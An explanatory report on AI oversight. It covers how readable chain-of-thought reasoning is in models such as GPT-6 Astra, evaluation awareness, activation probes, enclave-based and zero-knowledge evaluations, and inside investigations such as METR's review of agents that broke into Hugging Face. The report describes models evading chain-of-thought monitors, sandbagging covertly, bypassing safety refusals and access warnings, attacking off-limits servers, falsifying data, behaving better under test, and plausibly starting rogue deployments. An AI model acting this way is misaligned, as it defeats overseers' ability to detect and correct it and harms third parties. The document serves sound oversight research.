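Controllability is how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request. The test gives the model an ordinary problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The score is the share of chains that comply. A low score is reassuring for inspectors, because a model that can't keep certain words out of its reasoning when asked probably can't keep a plan to misbehave out of it either. Longer chains are harder to control, so a fair comparison uses chains of similar length.

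### GPT-6 Astra

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details and includes results from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of 750–1,250 tokens that followed an instruction about their form (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
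| Chains that followed such an instruction (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time with no written reasoning (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate underperformance caught from the chain alone, in an adversarial test (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The minutes in the third row show how long people spend on the problems. UK AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of these problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

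When nobody pushed the models to hide anything, Astra's chains scored lower on monitorability than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra's chains are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared chains of equal length, but in two it didn't. In one of those two, on health questions, a planted change in the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while the chain contained a reason that appeared unrelated to the change. Chen and colleagues found the same failure in much weaker models.

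Oddly, Astra's final answers to those health questions acknowledged the planted change more often than Sol's did. Overall, monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. But part of that improvement is spurious. In one test, Astra scored higher because it hid confidential figures more clumsily.

Results were worse in the adversarial tests, where OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors. Astra sometimes got past monitors that read only the chain of thought, even in tasks where Sol rarely did. A sensitive monitor that also saw the model's actions caught nearly all the sabotage. Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch because the actions look like honest mistakes. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Fine-tuning therefore remains the better check on a suspiciously low score.

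OpenAI gave Astra difficult maths problems to solve secretly while it was writing software. Astra could solve these problems only with 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of output, and a monitor that saw everything caught it every time. Astra apparently can't disguise long reasoning as unrelated text, so OpenAI suggests that the risk may largely be confined to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. This slightly understates the risk, because a model could also use its chain of thought for the innocent-looking parts of a harmful task without revealing the task's purpose.

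UK AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. Outsiders who have only summaries are worse off, because up to 80% of the summaries were missing in UK AISI's tests on long simulated cyberattacks.

These figures all describe the original GPT-6 Astra. They may not hold for GPT-6.2 Astra, because each round of training can change how monitorable a model's chain of thought is.

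### Recurrent depth and the dispute over its effects

A standard language model passes each token through its stack of layers once, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to write something. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write out an intermediate result and read it back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives this as one of two reasons why chains of thought were readable. The other was that models were bad at suppressing information even when told to, which is much less true of Astra.

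Recurrent depth weakens the first reason, because the model sends its activations through some of its layers several times before producing a token, and the extra passes leave no text. If a model has 100 layers and runs 40 of them three times, each token gets 60 + 3 × 40 = 180 layers' worth of sequential computation. Some researchers have gone further and fed a model's final activations back in as its next input, so that it reasons in lists of numbers rather than words. This is called latent reasoning, and a model that relied on it entirely would leave a monitor with almost nothing to read.

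The week OpenAI released Astra, the technology news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth and that this made its reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI disputed the report, according to Mills (2026) in *AI models are becoming unknowable*. The company told Mills that Astra does write out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that OpenAI didn't intend this.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded publicly that the depth of computation in its current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That rules out a model that loops hundreds of times before each word, but not a modest amount of looping, as in the example above. Outsiders can't convert his comparison into a number of steps because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture.

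OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not cause the rise in controllability, and "fairly confident" that it did not significantly reward or penalize the chain's content directly. It found that controllability increased during reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards successful answers, and that it correlated with models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning. The cause remains unknown, and only OpenAI could run a direct test, which would compare two models that differ only in whether they have the loop.

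Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, offers a broader explanation. Models have become more capable without written reasoning and better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. They also increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. This is a problem because, according to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), penalizing a model's "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intent.

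If Pachocki is right, avoiding recurrent depth would slow the decline but not stop it.

### The evidence that Astra behaves better

OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it misbehaves less than Sol and that monitoring is only a second line of defence. Astra did much better than Sol in the tests.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
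| Tried to get round an access warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits server planted in a hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work, without instructions on when to ask for approval | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task (Apollo Research) | 36% | 0.17% |
| Took a seriously objectionable action in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

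OpenAI built the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model can't have learned to pass them specifically. OpenAI designed the planted-server test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face looking for benchmark answers.

The last row comes from the most realistic test. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' past work and had each model continue from the same point. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations as seriously objectionable and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to be chance. But the monitor relies on the chain of thought, and Astra's reveals less. The two models could be equally prone to such actions if the monitor caught Astra's less than half as often as Sol's. A detection gap that large seems unlikely for conspicuous actions, such as deleting a user's data without asking, and more plausible for subtle ones.

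The other rows mostly count what the models did, so shorter chains don't explain those results. External testers still found serious misbehaviour. UK AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and UK AISI doesn't yet know whether Astra would have attacked targets it believed were real.

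### Models that recognise a test

That uncertainty affects all the behavioural evidence. A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had only three days for its tests and considers the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence either way.

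OpenAI tried to correct for the problem by dropping every task on which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This is reassuring only if Astra usually writes down its suspicions that it is being tested, and it writes down less than its predecessors. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its account to emphasize that it measures only the reasoning about grading and monitoring that a model puts into words.

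Such reasoning can affect behaviour. In a 2025 experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the o3 model took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from its users, in 13.2% of cases. When the researchers removed the reasoning in which o3 recognised that it was being tested, the rate rose to 24.2%. By that measure, a tester who relied on the first figure would have underestimated the rate of covert actions by nearly half.

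Removing the written passages can't remove awareness that the model never wrote down. In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview and found unverbalized awareness in 6.5% of cases and verbalized awareness in 0.8%, so someone who read only the written reasoning would have missed about eight of every nine cases of awareness.

The research lab Transluce found in August 2026 that models also adapt to who seems to be asking. The hospital's adviser should therefore send some questions that read as if a busy purchasing clerk had typed them and others that sound like an audit, and compare the answers.

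### Reading the activations

To find what a model leaves unwritten, an inspector has to examine its activations. The simplest tool is a probe, the small classifier described earlier. To build one for evaluation awareness, researchers collect activations from conversations that are obviously tests and from others that are obviously real. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b, so that for a new list of activations h the probability of test-awareness is:

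p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Calculating it takes so little compute that a developer could do it for every token.

A probe detects whatever distinguished the two sets of examples, which may not be what its makers intended it to detect. If all the test conversations were tidier than the real ones, the probe may have learned to detect tidiness. Most of a probe's alarms can also be false when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If one answer in 100 is deceptive, only about 16% of its alarms will be correct.

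Even an accurate probe shows only that information is present in a model's activations, not that the model uses it. Baherwani and colleagues trained probes to predict the right answer to a counting problem from Qwen3-235B's activations during the filler. Both the probes and the model did better when the filler was a list of animals than when it was a list of Fibonacci numbers. To test for a causal effect, the researchers copied activations from the animal runs into the Fibonacci runs. Copying those from roughly the first third of the layers recovered more than 90% of the difference in performance. Such an intervention is much better evidence than a probe alone, though the researchers caution that the copied activations may only have steered later computation.

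An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to take another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in words, such as "What does the model believe about this conversation?" Unlike a probe, it doesn't need new labelled examples for each question, so it can suggest possibilities that the inspector hadn't thought of. But it can also produce a fluent description that the activations don't support, which may be based only on the topic of the conversation. An inspector should treat its descriptions as leads and check them by changing the relevant activations and seeing whether the inspected model's behaviour changes.

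OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as a complement to reading the chain of thought. The hospital can't use either tool itself, because both require access to the model's activations.

### What readable reasoning is worth

Developers could preserve readable reasoning by giving up some performance, for instance by avoiding recurrent depth or making models write more before acting. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asks developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers publish standardized tests of monitorability, but neither document requires them to give up performance for readable reasoning.

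Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, take the firmer position that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". They are concerned with accountability and begin with the Hugging Face break-in, which supports their position. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate it, says the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought and that hidden reasoning would have greatly undermined their work. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, instead stress prevention, because a monitor that detects a worrying intention can stop the model before it acts.

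Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, by contrast, considers the chain of thought too fragile to be the basis of long-term safety, and thinks it is a mistake to make its readability a principle that everyone coordinates around. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that the fact that a tool may eventually break is no reason to break it now, when nothing can replace it. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also calls the chain of thought the best current tool, and rejects the idea that reading activations makes it unnecessary.

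Achiam is probably right about the long run, given how much changed between Sol and Astra. But that is a better reason to fund other methods than to give up the chain of thought early. People investigating the next break-in will need evidence they can read, and activation methods can't yet provide it as reliably as the chain of thought does.

Competition gives developers a reason to let models reason without text. Baherwani and colleagues point out that such reasoning can be cheaper to run and that rivals can't distil reasoning they can't read. A company that gives it up alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Pachocki therefore wants mandatory safety standards, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies, and expects voluntary slowdowns until they exist. OpenAI has promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways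 to demonstrate alignment, but its system card doesn't specify the limit.

A numerical limit would also need a test that models can't manipulate. Astra's score on one test fell when OpenAI asked it to be less monitorable, but didn't change when OpenAI asked it to be more monitorable. A model could therefore score normally when tested but reveal less of its reasoning in use. Outside auditors would need raw chains of thought from both testing and use, and from earlier models, to notice this. Apollo had no access to Sol's chains of thought, so it had to compare Astra's evaluation awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

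## Testing and proving without revealing the model

An evaluator who tests a closed model through its API sends the developer every question in readable form. The developer may then train its next model on those questions, deliberately or because its training data includes the logs, in which case later scores will partly measure memorization. The hospital's adviser runs this risk with the paired questions about cloud companies, since a developer that noticed them could train the chatbot to answer just those questions evenly. A government that wants to know whether a model can help build a biological weapon may not want to show the developer its questions.

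The evaluator could keep the questions secret by running the model on its own machines, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no external evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights just to protect a test (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026). Usually the evaluator settles for a contract in which the developer promises not to log the questions. The evaluator can't check whether the developer keeps that promise.

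### A double-blind test of Gemini

In August 2026, Google DeepMind let outsiders test a closed model under an arrangement meant to hide the testers' questions from Google and the model's weights from the testers. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest in a family that Google released in 2025. AVERI, a nonprofit that develops methods for auditing AI companies, ran one test with questions that no model had ever processed. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons maintains, and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another test with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

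Both tests took place in a secure enclave, whose attestation report tells outsiders which code is running. An enclave normally protects one customer from the company that owns the machine, but here it also had to protect two users of the same machine from each other. Trask and colleagues describe how PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, handles this:

1. One side rents the machine and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other privileges.
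2. Both sides request an attestation report and check it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a fake model or fake questions for the other to practise on.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the questions and any code for analysing the answers.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
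6. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they agreed on in advance.

The code review is the difficult step, because the code can also contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only operations on an agreed list. A language model consists mostly of simple steps, such as multiplying and adding arrays of numbers, which open-source libraries provide and which can't send anything over a network. A program checks the hidden lines against the list. An evaluator can then approve the hidden code without reading it, knowing that it can't send the questions to the developer.

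This protects the questions, but the developer could still run a different model from the one it named, even if the hidden code only multiplies and adds.

Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its test, according to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The public therefore knows that two organizations managed to run such a test, but not how well Gemini did.

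The machine had a single NVIDIA H100 graphics processor (GPU) and an Intel processor that encrypted the memory. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, a figure they took from NVIDIA and didn't measure in the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review were a much bigger obstacle than computing.

### What AVERI had to take on trust

The pilot did not fully follow its design. Rebuilding Gemini's software entirely from open-source operations would have taken too much engineering work, so some of Google's proprietary code stayed in. AVERI accepted this arrangement knowing that it could neither read that code nor have it checked against the list.

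AVERI also couldn't fully verify the operating system. Google publishes the source code and the measurements that an attestation report should contain, and outsiders have validated the process that produces the measurements from the code. But that process uses Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can build the same system from the source and confirm that the measurements match.

The most awkward gap is that Google's services sign and verify the attestation report. An enclave is supposed to keep data secret unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together to break it, but here the cloud company was also the developer being tested. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is true if Google's systems worked as Google described, but the enclave was meant to remove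 the need to trust Google.

The pilot still protected the questions better than a promise not to log them would have. To read them, Google would have had to tamper with its attestation service or hide spying code in Gemini's software, and either would be much harder to explain than a forgotten log file. The arrangement therefore protects well against accidental leaks but less well against deliberate spying by Google. Running the test on another company's cloud, with an independent verifier, would help, but Google would then have to place its weights in a competitor's data centre.

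### Other tests in enclaves

OpenMined had rehearsed the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, in a trial that Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the test.

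The trial hid less than the Gemini pilot did. Anthropic could read the evaluation code, as *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) notes, and the researcher running the test could see the model's full architecture. OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial missed its central goal because neither side had brought a real secret. But the trial was stronger in one respect, because the attestation was verified by Microsoft and NVIDIA, not by the company under test.

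A system from the University of Cambridge links the tested model to the answers that customers later receive, which the Gemini pilot did not do. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into three stages. If the model is too big to run in an enclave, an enclave first makes a smaller copy by rounding the weights and signs a statement that the copy came from the original. Next, an enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the score to digests of the model and the test. Finally, an enclave serves customers. It loads the weights only if their digest matches the published one, and it signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's digest and the score. The hospital could keep these signatures and prove years later that the audited model had written a particular summary.

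The prototype was slow because its enclaves had no GPU. It ran Llama 3.1 8B, rounded to 4 bits, at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. The 4-bit model scored 51.4% on a standard knowledge test and the 16-bit model scored 58.9%, partly because the two setups allowed different amounts of text. So a signed statement that one model came from another doesn't make their scores interchangeable.

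Newer hardware has removed most of this overhead. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave with eight GPUs. The software also recorded the model's activations, which the Gemini pilot didn't provide and which an inspector would need to look for a hidden objective. Encryption slowed this work by about a third, compared with 6.7% for ordinary use of the same model. Recording activations makes the main processor send the GPUs many more separate instructions, all of which the enclave has to encrypt. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service, and the weights in this test were not secret.

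### Replacing the hardware with a proof

All of these tests rely on the chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof instead uses mathematics to show that someone did a computation correctly, without revealing the secret inputs.

The developer begins by publishing a commitment c to the weights. Suppose the test has N questions x₁ to x_N with correct answers a₁ to a_N. The developer then proves that it knows weights W for which:

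H(W) = c and (1/N) Σ_i [f(x_i, W) = a_i] = s

H is the function that computes the commitment, f is the model, and the square bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Together, the two conditions mean that the committed model scored s. Anyone can check the proof without seeing W.

It may seem odd that someone can check a computation without repeating it. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, which has a simple shortcut. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C, where a semicolon separates the rows:

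A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

Once the developer has fixed C, the checker picks random numbers, such as r = (3, 5), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Both come to (167, 379). If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, Cr would be (167, 384) and the check would fail. For matrices with a thousand rows, the check takes a few hundred times less arithmetic than multiplying them. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea. They draw the random numbers from such a large range that an error almost never goes undetected, and they work on committed, disguised numbers, so the checker never sees the weights.

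*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind, tested on image classifiers, small language models and several other types of model. The system makes one proof for each answer or, for a language model, one for each token. The developer can publish all the answers with their proofs, or a single proof of the total score. Publishing everything lets outsiders calculate figures the developer left out, such as whether a face-recognition model makes more mistakes with women's faces, but it also gives competitors material for copying the model. A developer with something to hide would choose the single score, so an inspector should ask for a proved score for each group.

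These proofs keep the model secret but reveal the evaluator's questions to the developer, which has to process them to make the proof. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) makes this objection to South and colleagues' system and to a similar one called ZKAudit. The evaluator can partly address it by requiring the developer to commit to the model's weights before seeing the questions, so that the developer can't adjust that model to them. But the evaluator will need new questions for the next model, and an early commitment doesn't help a government whose questions are themselves dangerous.

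### How long a proof takes

Until recently, proofs worked only for models much smaller than the leading ones. zkLLM, a system from 2024, handled up to 13 billion weights and took up to 15 minutes for one run of the model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which company staff developed with outside cryptographers. Anthropic wants customers to be able to detect a relay that substitutes a cheaper model or an attacker who alters the answers. Solberg's *Sable* (2026), published the same month, introduced a competing system and compared it with FlashProve.

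| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | One run of the model | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion | By default, the one token that follows a 1,024-token text | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | Yes |

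The times come from separate tests, so they are only roughly comparable. The figure for zkLLM is from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which proposes a method that needs much less computation. The provider commits to every intermediate number in the computation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along one path through the network. The customer can check them in about 12 milliseconds. But this discloses some of the weights and activations, and checking a single path can miss an error elsewhere.

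Sable covers more of the reply than FlashProve. It proves every token, the random choices between tokens and the point where the model stopped. FlashProve doesn't check random choices, and it accepts a truncated reply as valid. However, each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model, so Sable in its present form suits open models.

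Anthropic had a computer check the mathematical argument that FlashProve's method is sound and hides the weights. The software that implements the method has only had ordinary testing, so a programming error could still undermine it.

Proving every answer would take a lot of computing. FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as long as running the model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long, and its proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. South and colleagues suggest that the provider answer at once and produce a proof later, only if the customer asks for one. If customers challenged one answer in a thousand, proofs that took 95 times as long as running the model would add less than 10% to the provider's computing. The hospital could challenge answers at random, along with any that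 looked suspicious.

### Proving what the developer trained on

ZKAudit, the system in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), also covers how the developer made the model, which a proved score doesn't show. The developer commits to the training data and the weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then ask for any calculation on the committed files, and the developer returns the result with a proof. For example, a rightsholder could ask whether a book is in the data, or the hospital could ask how many fine-tuning examples mention the developer's cloud company.

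ZKAudit worked on image classifiers and simple recommender systems. Large language models are much harder because training them repeats a larger calculation a vast number of times. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as orders of magnitude more complex to prove than inference, which is running a finished model. The system in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), whose title includes "proof of training", certifies a trained model but not the training run that produced it. For a model with 13 billion weights, the proof took 131 seconds on a 512-token text and covered only some of the model's operations. Committing to the weights took roughly another half hour.

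Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a more practical method in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Instead of proving the whole run, the developer keeps records that let an inspector repeat parts of it:

1. Before training, the developer commits to a random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. This stops it from choosing an order that favours a particular result.
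2. During training, it regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. It commits to each checkpoint and to the data used between one checkpoint and the next.
3. Afterwards, the inspector picks some of these segments at random, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

If the developer secretly used other data in a segment, the inspector's copy will have different weights from the developer's. Rounding also causes small differences, so the inspector has to allow some tolerance, and a dishonest developer can try to keep the differences caused by cheating within it.

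The inspector doesn't need to repeat much of the training. If a fraction q of the segments is false, the chance that k random checks catch at least one is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

If 5% of segments are false, 60 random checks have a 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. If the run has 10,000 segments of equal length, the 60 checks take 0.6% of the original computing. Storage is a bigger burden. For a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each, 10,000 checkpoints would fill 10 petabytes, even without the extra data that training software needs to resume a run.

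Random checks are much worse at finding a small deception. If the developer put its slanted examples about cloud companies in only one of the 10,000 segments, sixty checks would have a 0.6% chance of finding that segment. The inspector should therefore repeat all of the fine-tuning, which is far shorter than pretraining and the most likely place for such examples, and check the rest at random.

Choi and colleagues also found a check that takes less compute because it needs no retraining. A model temporarily memorizes text it was just trained on, so its loss on a training segment's data should be unusually low at the next checkpoint. If the loss isn't unusually low, the developer probably never used the data it listed. The check can't detect text that the developer used but left off the list.

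The inspector has to read the data and the checkpoints to do any of this, so the method doesn't keep them secret. An enclave could rerun the training segments instead and report only whether the results matched the checkpoints. A match shows that the listed data produced the weights, but someone still has to search that data for slanted or poisoned text.

### Whether customers get the model that passed

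The model in a proof can differ slightly from the one that customers use. Proof systems need exact whole-number arithmetic, which commercial services don't use, so FlashProve and Sable convert each model to a whole-number version. On Wikipedia text, FlashProve's version gave a different most likely next token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one sample and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5, the figure was 13.7%. Two other models that Solberg converted scored within 1.7 points of the originals on knowledge and maths tests, so the versions are similar in ability. But a developer's proofs apply to the model its customers use only if it serves them the whole-number version.

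In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by proving claims about the service as it actually runs. Song is an independent researcher, and the project isn't Anthropic's. The provider commits to the deployed weights, the rounding format and the hidden system prompt. It answers customers normally and records the computation, including any hidden reasoning. It then proves that randomly chosen parts of this record are correct to within normal rounding error.

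Sixty pieces would not be enough here. To let anyone check the proof later, Song has the provider calculate the random choice from its own committed record. A dishonest provider could change an irrelevant detail and recalculate until the choice missed every false piece. With 5% of the pieces false and 60 checks, that would take only about 22 attempts on average. Song assumes that a cheat can make 2^64 attempts. If half the work is false, each check misses with probability 1/2, so with 105 checks the chance that any attempt succeeds is at most:

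2^64 × (1/2)^105 = 2^−41

Song requires 105 checks in each of three categories, or 315 in all. Catching a provider that falsified only a tenth of the work would take 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving.

At the default setting, a provider could therefore falsify just under half of the computation and still pass. The check is adequate for catching a relay that swaps the whole model, but it wouldn't protect the hospital from a biased recommendation. Changing one token may be enough to name company B instead of company A, and Song says the system isn't guaranteed to catch such small changes. The prototype is also at an early stage. It took 450 seconds to prove a response from a model with 0.6 billion weights, in a weaker mode that needs an outside source of random numbers. Part of the argument that its proofs reveal nothing is unfinished.

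The Gemini pilot has a simpler version of the same problem, because Trask and colleagues' procedure does not compare the weights in the enclave with those used to serve Google's customers. AVERI could have sent both the enclave and the public API a few questions it didn't mind revealing, then compared the replies statistically. The signed answers in *Attestable Audits* would be stronger evidence if the signature also covered the system prompt and any routing to other models.

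### Whether the test was worth passing

A developer can give a valid proof of a misleading score by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best result. Trask and colleagues mention a company that did this with 27 private versions on a public leaderboard. MINT Research identifies the company as Meta and says the testing took place before the release of Llama 4. If 27 equally good models each take a test with a standard error of one point, the best score will be about two points too high on average. To prevent this, the evaluator can require the developer to commit to one version before the test, or record every attempt in a public log.

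Keeping test questions secret doesn't ensure that they are good questions. A model may still detect that a question is a test even if its developer has never seen it, and the test will miss a trigger phrase that none of the questions contain. Even if the developer proved that its chatbot had recommended each cloud company equally often in 10,000 paired questions, the hospital would still have to ask who wrote the questions and whether they resembled its own purchasing decisions.

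## Sending investigators into the company

A proof can show that a chatbot passed a test, but not what the developer's staff intended or knew. To find out whether anyone trained the hospital's chatbot to favour the developer's own cloud company, somebody has to read the fine-tuning files and talk to the people who made them. Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to allow this, and they can refuse even a government body. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Investigators therefore have to negotiate access before an inside review, and if they concede too much in the negotiation, they can't make up for it later.

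### Agreeing on the terms

Suppose several hospitals together persuade the developer to admit three investigators. The investigation should test a claim that could be proved false, such as "we never rewarded the model for recommending our company", because a review of "the chatbot's fairness" could reach almost any conclusion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this design, with the developer's own safety claims as the ones to test.

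The agreement should allow for a return visit, because investigators often don't know what to ask for until they have seen the first batch of files. Investigators should also search the data themselves. If the developer's staff search it instead, the investigators need to know which search the staff ran and how much it left out.

Documents are of little use without someone to explain them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, as saying that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. Investigators should therefore choose whom to interview and hold the interviews without managers present.

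The developer will want to keep trade secrets out of the report. In return, the investigators should be allowed to say that the developer removed material and whether their conclusions depend on that material. The developer can reasonably ask to correct errors before publication, but it shouldn't be able to block the report. It also shouldn't pay the investigators a fee that depends on the result.

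### A planned review of four companies

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests leading AI models, tried out such terms with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It published the results in May as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The review asked whether AI agents at work inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It went as follows:

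1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
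4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on it but not stop it.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. Nobody could have reached METR's conclusion by testing public models alone, because it depends partly on how well each company monitors its own agents.

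These terms were better than METR's earlier ones, which required it to submit some reports for approval. But any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. The companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant.

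METR openly says it accepted this because it needs good relations with the companies. It therefore objected only to the more serious redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that mattered little to its conclusions. A reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems right. The omitted facts were probably unflattering more often than not, so the criticism in such a report deserves more trust than the reassurance.

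### An urgent review of one incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, working together without permission. On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, under contract to METR. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26.

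The investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI's office but spent six, over three visits. The evidence changed considerably between the first visit and the last.

| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | Limit on AI use for reading them |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 285, which OpenAI found by searching for signs of the intrusion | 40 million tokens a minute |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 | 180 million |
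| August 15–16 | A further, overlapping set of 1,196, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board | 400 million |

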